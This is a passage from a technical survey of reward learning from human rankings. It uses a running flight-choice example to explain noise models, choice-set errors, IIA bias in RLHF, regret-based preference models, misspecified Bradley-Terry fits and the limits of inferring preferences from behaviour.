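For Alice, this would distort the comparison the learner most needs. Suppose β is 1 when she picks her favourite of the three flights, but 0.5 when she orders the other two. She then ranks the 8-dollar daytime flight above the 6-dollar red-eye 62 percent of the time instead of 73 percent. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both choices will infer that n, the amount she would pay to avoid a night flight, is 2.50 dollars instead of 3. If she ordered those two flights at random, it would infer that n is 2, the value that makes them equally good, and it would infer the same for anyone else who ordered them at random, even someone who didn't mind night flights.

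The simplest remedy is to discard the lower ranks, but that also discards what they reveal about the rejected options. Hausman and Ruud instead let the noise change down the list, which amounts to a separate β for each pick:

$$P(\sigma \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(\beta_i\, r(\sigma_i))}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} \exp(\beta_i\, r(\sigma_j))}$$

The researcher fixes β₁ and estimates the others. If the estimates decrease down the list, people are becoming less consistent. But a low β₂ and a small difference in reward both make the last two places look random. With only Alice's three flights, the learner would have to tell these explanations apart using her first choices, which provide little information about n.

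People may also differ in how far down they can rank. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, assume that each person ranks some number m of options properly and orders the rest at random. If p_m is the share of people who can rank m options, the probability of a ranking is

$$P(\sigma) = \sum_{m=0}^{K-1} \frac{p_m}{(K-m)!} \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\exp(r(\sigma_i))}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} \exp(r(\sigma_j))}$$

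The model estimates these shares along with the weights, so it can use the lower ranks of people who seem able to provide them.

Vijfvinkel (2017), in *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data*, tested a model that allows for differences in people's ability to rank. Simulated people each ranked four options, but only 40 percent could rank all four. Another 30 percent could rank only their top two, and 30 percent could identify only their favourite. For a true weight of −0.75, the standard model gave an estimate of −0.32 from full rankings, while the model with varying ability gave −0.76. Estimates from first choices alone also averaged −0.76, but varied slightly more between samples.

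Vijfvinkel also fitted the models to real rankings of six gaming platforms by 90 Dutch students. The estimated weight on already owning a platform was 1.74 from first choices but 0.95 from full rankings. The model that allowed ranking ability to vary gave an estimate of 1.69, and estimated that 44 percent of the students could rank everything and 23 percent could rank nothing. But these percentages may not measure ability, because they can also reflect differences in people's weights. In another simulation, people had different weights but everyone ranked perfectly, and the model still estimated that 40 percent of them couldn't rank anything.

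Yan and Yoo offer a different explanation for the shrinking weights, in which nobody is careless. Plackett-Luce treats each pick as a fresh choice from what remains, which is valid only if the noise in people's rewards follows the Gumbel distribution. With other noise, the earlier picks affect the probabilities of the later ones. In their example, people rank three options using the same rewards from top to bottom, but the noise is uniform:

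| | True reward | Estimate from first choices | Estimate from full rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option | 2.22 | 2.21 | 1.85 |
| Middle option | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| Worst option (fixed at 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who saw the last two columns would probably conclude that people had stopped paying attention.

Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, tried to separate the two explanations by replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise, which gives a probit model. In simulations with eight options, the standard model's weights shrank at lower ranks when the noise was normal, uniform or logistic, even though the simulated people were equally careful at every rank. The probit weights shrank much less.

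Nair and colleagues then estimated how consistency changed with rank in two real surveys. In the survey of gaming platforms, the decline was statistically significant at several ranks under the standard model but at none under probit. They take this as very strong evidence that the wrong model caused the decline. That seems too strong for such a small sample, especially since the probit estimates also fell. The second survey had 903 rankings of four hypothetical buses by operators in Hong Kong. Its decline was significant even under probit, but much smaller than under the standard model. So people probably do take somewhat less care with lower ranks, though the effect may be smaller than older studies reported.

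Probit makes the opposite error when the noise is Gumbel, and its weights grow at lower ranks. *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) presents an estimator that doesn't assume a particular noise distribution. With full rankings, it also allows people to have different weights. But its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of people, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four.

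### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what someone was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

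The same mistake could occur with Alice if a travel site hid the 7-dollar overnight nonstop and she bought the 8-dollar daytime flight. A learner that assumes she saw all three flights will infer that n > 1 + s, where s is what she would pay to avoid a stop. In fact, n < 1 + s.

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the robot's assumed choice set relates to the real one, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in either set. They simulated people demonstrating routes through grids with patches of lava, and tested 24 cases of each kind. The table shows regret relative to a robot that knows the real choice set, so regret can be negative.

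| Class | Assumed choice set | Best option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only part of the real set | In both sets | 0.04 |
| A2 | The real set plus extra options | In both sets | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlaps the real set | In both sets | −0.001 |
| B2 | The real set plus extra options | Only in the assumed set | 0.23 |
| B3 | Partly overlaps the real set | Only in the assumed set | 2.06 |

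The median regret was zero in every class, so most of these errors did no harm. The average for B3 is high because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In one B3 example, the person could choose only between two bad routes and demonstrated the slightly better one. Every other route the robot imagined was shorter and crossed less lava, so it inferred that the person preferred long routes that crossed a lot of lava.

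The paper suggests that a robot should assume a large choice set, since this makes B3, which causes the worst errors, less likely. But the robot may then assume too large a set, which is the more ordinary B2 error. This happened in the peanut example and in the paper's one test of a realistic bias, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and the robot's regret was 0.67.

An explicit list removes much of the problem, because the learner no longer has to guess what was available. But if Alice skims a list of ten flights and leaves the ones she hasn't read at the bottom, the learner will infer that she dislikes them. Shorter lists should make this less likely. Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, so their regret figures don't measure how serious the problem is for rankings.

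### Near-duplicate options

Even when people consider every option, similar options can mislead a learner that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) imagine that 60 percent of people prefer one type of answer and 40 percent prefer another, and that nobody cares which answer of their preferred type they get. If a query contains two answers of the popular type and one of the other, people choose each of the first two 30 percent of the time and the third 40 percent of the time. A learner that fits the Boltzmann model to these choices will give the third answer the highest reward, although most people like it least.

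An experiment with a real reward model produced this failure. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent of the time. It chose informative answers about 70 percent of the time, regardless of how many the query included. When each training query had one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of tests. When each query had one concise answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50 percent.

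The three informative answers split the vote, winning about 23 percent each, while the short one won 30 percent. The experiment used a single prompt and no human annotators, but Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on who is choosing.

They also proved when this failure occurs with unlimited data. The learned reward favours the less popular type of answer if, in queries that contain both types, the more popular type's average share of the answers is larger than the share of people who prefer it. With two answers per query, each type's share is always half, so the reward favours the type that most people prefer. With four answers per query, a language model that writes in the popular style 80 percent of the time gives that style an average share of 66 percent in these queries, so the reward would favour the other style even if 60 percent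 of people preferred the popular one. Training is therefore more likely to push the model away from the popular style if the model already uses it often.

Full rankings help here, but the result depends on how the learner uses them. In the example with three answers, suppose that everyone ranks their preferred type first and orders similar answers at random. The Plackett-Luce model now correctly gives the third answer a lower reward than the other two, but the difference is 0.69 instead of the 0.41 that direct comparisons would give. This bias favours the duplicated type, and is large enough that the third answer would still score slightly lower if 55 percent of people preferred it.

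Splitting the full rankings into pairs gives the correct difference, because preferences split 60 to 40 in every pair of unlike answers. Xu and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that converting choices into pairs might also make learning from larger queries more robust. The conversion doesn't help in this example if people name only their favourite, because the third answer then beats each of the others 40 percent of the time and loses to each 30 percent. The learner makes the same mistake as before.

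### Judging the outcome or the decision

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people comparing two trajectories judge how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour, rather than the total reward in each.

Suppose that on Monday the 6-dollar red-eye was the only flight left, and Alice's program bought it. On Tuesday all three flights were available, and it bought the 8-dollar daytime flight. Monday's flight has a reward of −14 and Tuesday's −13, so if Alice ranks by reward with β = 1, she prefers Tuesday's result 73 percent of the time. But the best flight available on Tuesday had a reward of −10, so the program fell short by 3 that day and by 0 on Monday. If she ranks by shortfall, she prefers Monday's result 95 percent of the time. A learner that assumes she is ranking by reward would then infer that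 the red-eye's reward is 3 higher than the daytime flight's, when it is 1 lower.

The same ambiguity affects short clips of behaviour, because a clip can end in a good or bad position. Where actions have predictable results, the shortfall of a clip ξ that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T is

$$\text{shortfall}(\xi) = V^*(s_0) - \left[r(\xi) + V^*(s_T)\right]$$

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can still collect from state s. Knox and colleagues use "regret" to measure the quality of the behaviour in a clip, whereas a learner's regret measures how much reward the learner loses by acting on the wrong reward function.

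To find out which quantity people use, the researchers taught participants the rewards in a grid-world delivery game and asked them to compare clips. The shortfall model predicted their answers better than the usual model, and using it to infer rewards from those answers led to better policies. This is direct evidence from people, but the game was simple and they had been taught its rewards. In a complicated task, people may not know what the best behaviour would have been.

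Switching models also requires more computation, because the learner has to solve a planning problem to calculate V* for each reward it considers. Avoiding that work was a major advantage of learning from rankings. It is often easier to change what people are asked to rank. If every option is a complete trajectory from the same starting point, the two models agree, because V*(s₀) is the same for all of them and no reward remains to be collected at the end. Alice's ranking of three flights on the same day meets this condition.

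### What a misspecified fit recovers

Sometimes no reward function can reproduce a person's choices, even approximately. Suppose Alice prefers flight X to Y 90 percent of the time and Y to Z 90 percent of the time, but prefers X to Z only 60 percent of the time, perhaps because X and Z differ in so many ways that she finds them hard to compare. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two figures imply that she prefers X to Z almost 99 percent of the time.

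Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what happens when a learner fits the model anyway. With unlimited data, it minimises

$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} q_{ab}\; D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{ab} \,\|\, \hat p_{ab}\right)$$

where q_ab is how often the data compare a with b, p_ab is the true probability that a wins, and p̂_ab is the model's prediction. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly the prediction fits. The learner therefore finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, but "closest" depends on which pairs it asked about.

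If the learner has Alice compare the three pairs equally often, it estimates that X is 1.5 better than Z and that she prefers X 82 percent of the time. If it has her compare X with Y, and Y with Z, ten times as often as X with Z, the estimates rise to 3.7 and 98 percent, even though her preferences are the same.

More data doesn't fix this. Pukdee and colleagues trained a model on each of two sets of simulated choices, one that violated the Bradley-Terry assumption and one that satisfied it. They designed the sets to have the same best-fitting reward. After about 131,000 comparisons, the learned rewards were similarly close to that target, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the assumption failed, compared with 2.8 when it held. Checking only whether the reward has converged would therefore miss the problem.

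The paper also states that the model fits exactly if the winning and losing answers to each prompt come from independent sources. Editing a bad answer to make a good one breaks this condition, because each winner then depends on its loser. The condition is useful when researchers generate the comparisons themselves, but hard to test on an existing dataset of complex answers.

Since the fit depends on the comparisons, they should resemble the choices the learner will face. In another experiment, the researchers trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. Training on UltraFeedback's own comparisons gave an accuracy of 82 percent, while training on two safety-focused datasets gave 74 and 75 percent. A separate reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement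 with that model rather than with people. Still, a learner that must choose among second-best flights should probably not rely on comparisons that nearly always include the best one.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how they make mistakes. This is a problem for a learner that tries to correct all these errors by inferring both. The paper describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns the reward into behaviour. Many combinations produce the same behaviour. For example, a person who pursues a reward perfectly acts exactly like someone with the opposite reward who always does what is worst by that reward, and both act like someone who wants nothing and follows a fixed set of habits.

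Rankings don't escape this argument. The Plackett-Luce model depends only on the product of β and the rewards, and

$$(-\beta) \times (-r) = \beta \times r$$

Someone who enjoys high prices, stops and night flights, but reliably ranks against her own preferences, would therefore produce Alice's rankings with the same probabilities. Longer lists, more questions and new sets of flights would not help the learner distinguish her from Alice. If the learner accepted this explanation, it would buy the 6-dollar red-eye when all three flights were available, even though that flight is the worst of the three for Alice.

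The reversed explanation is only slightly more complicated than the sensible one, because it differs by only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the true one, so we can't rely on a preference for simplicity to exclude them. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone.

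One such assumption is that β is positive, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones. All the ranking methods described so far assume this in some form. The assumption seems hard to dispute and rules out complete reversal, but it doesn't rule out smaller systematic mistakes. Suppose Alice wouldn't mind a night flight, but ranks flights as if n were 3 because she overestimates how tired one would make her. Her rankings are the same as if she really disliked night flights, and β is positive in both cases. A learner that treats her rankings as accurate will spend up to 3 dollars to avoid a night flight she wouldn't mind.

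Researchers can also measure people's mistakes in tasks where the reward is already known, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β. This would easily reveal a person who reversed every preference. The learner must then assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals. That is plausible for slips caused by awkward controls, but less so for Alice's beliefs about tiredness, since a game with assigned scores would never test them.

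A learner could also use the assumptions people make when they infer each other's preferences, as in Jern and colleagues' experiments. If most people would consider a choice a mistake, the learner could treat it as one. But agreement is weaker evidence when people share a bias, because observers who also overestimate the effects of night flights would see nothing wrong with Alice's ranking.

Alice could also rank the flights again after she has taken them. If the daytime flight then drops to last place, the conflict between the two rankings suggests that she misjudged something. To rely on the second ranking, the learner must still assume that it reflects what she wants more accurately than the first.
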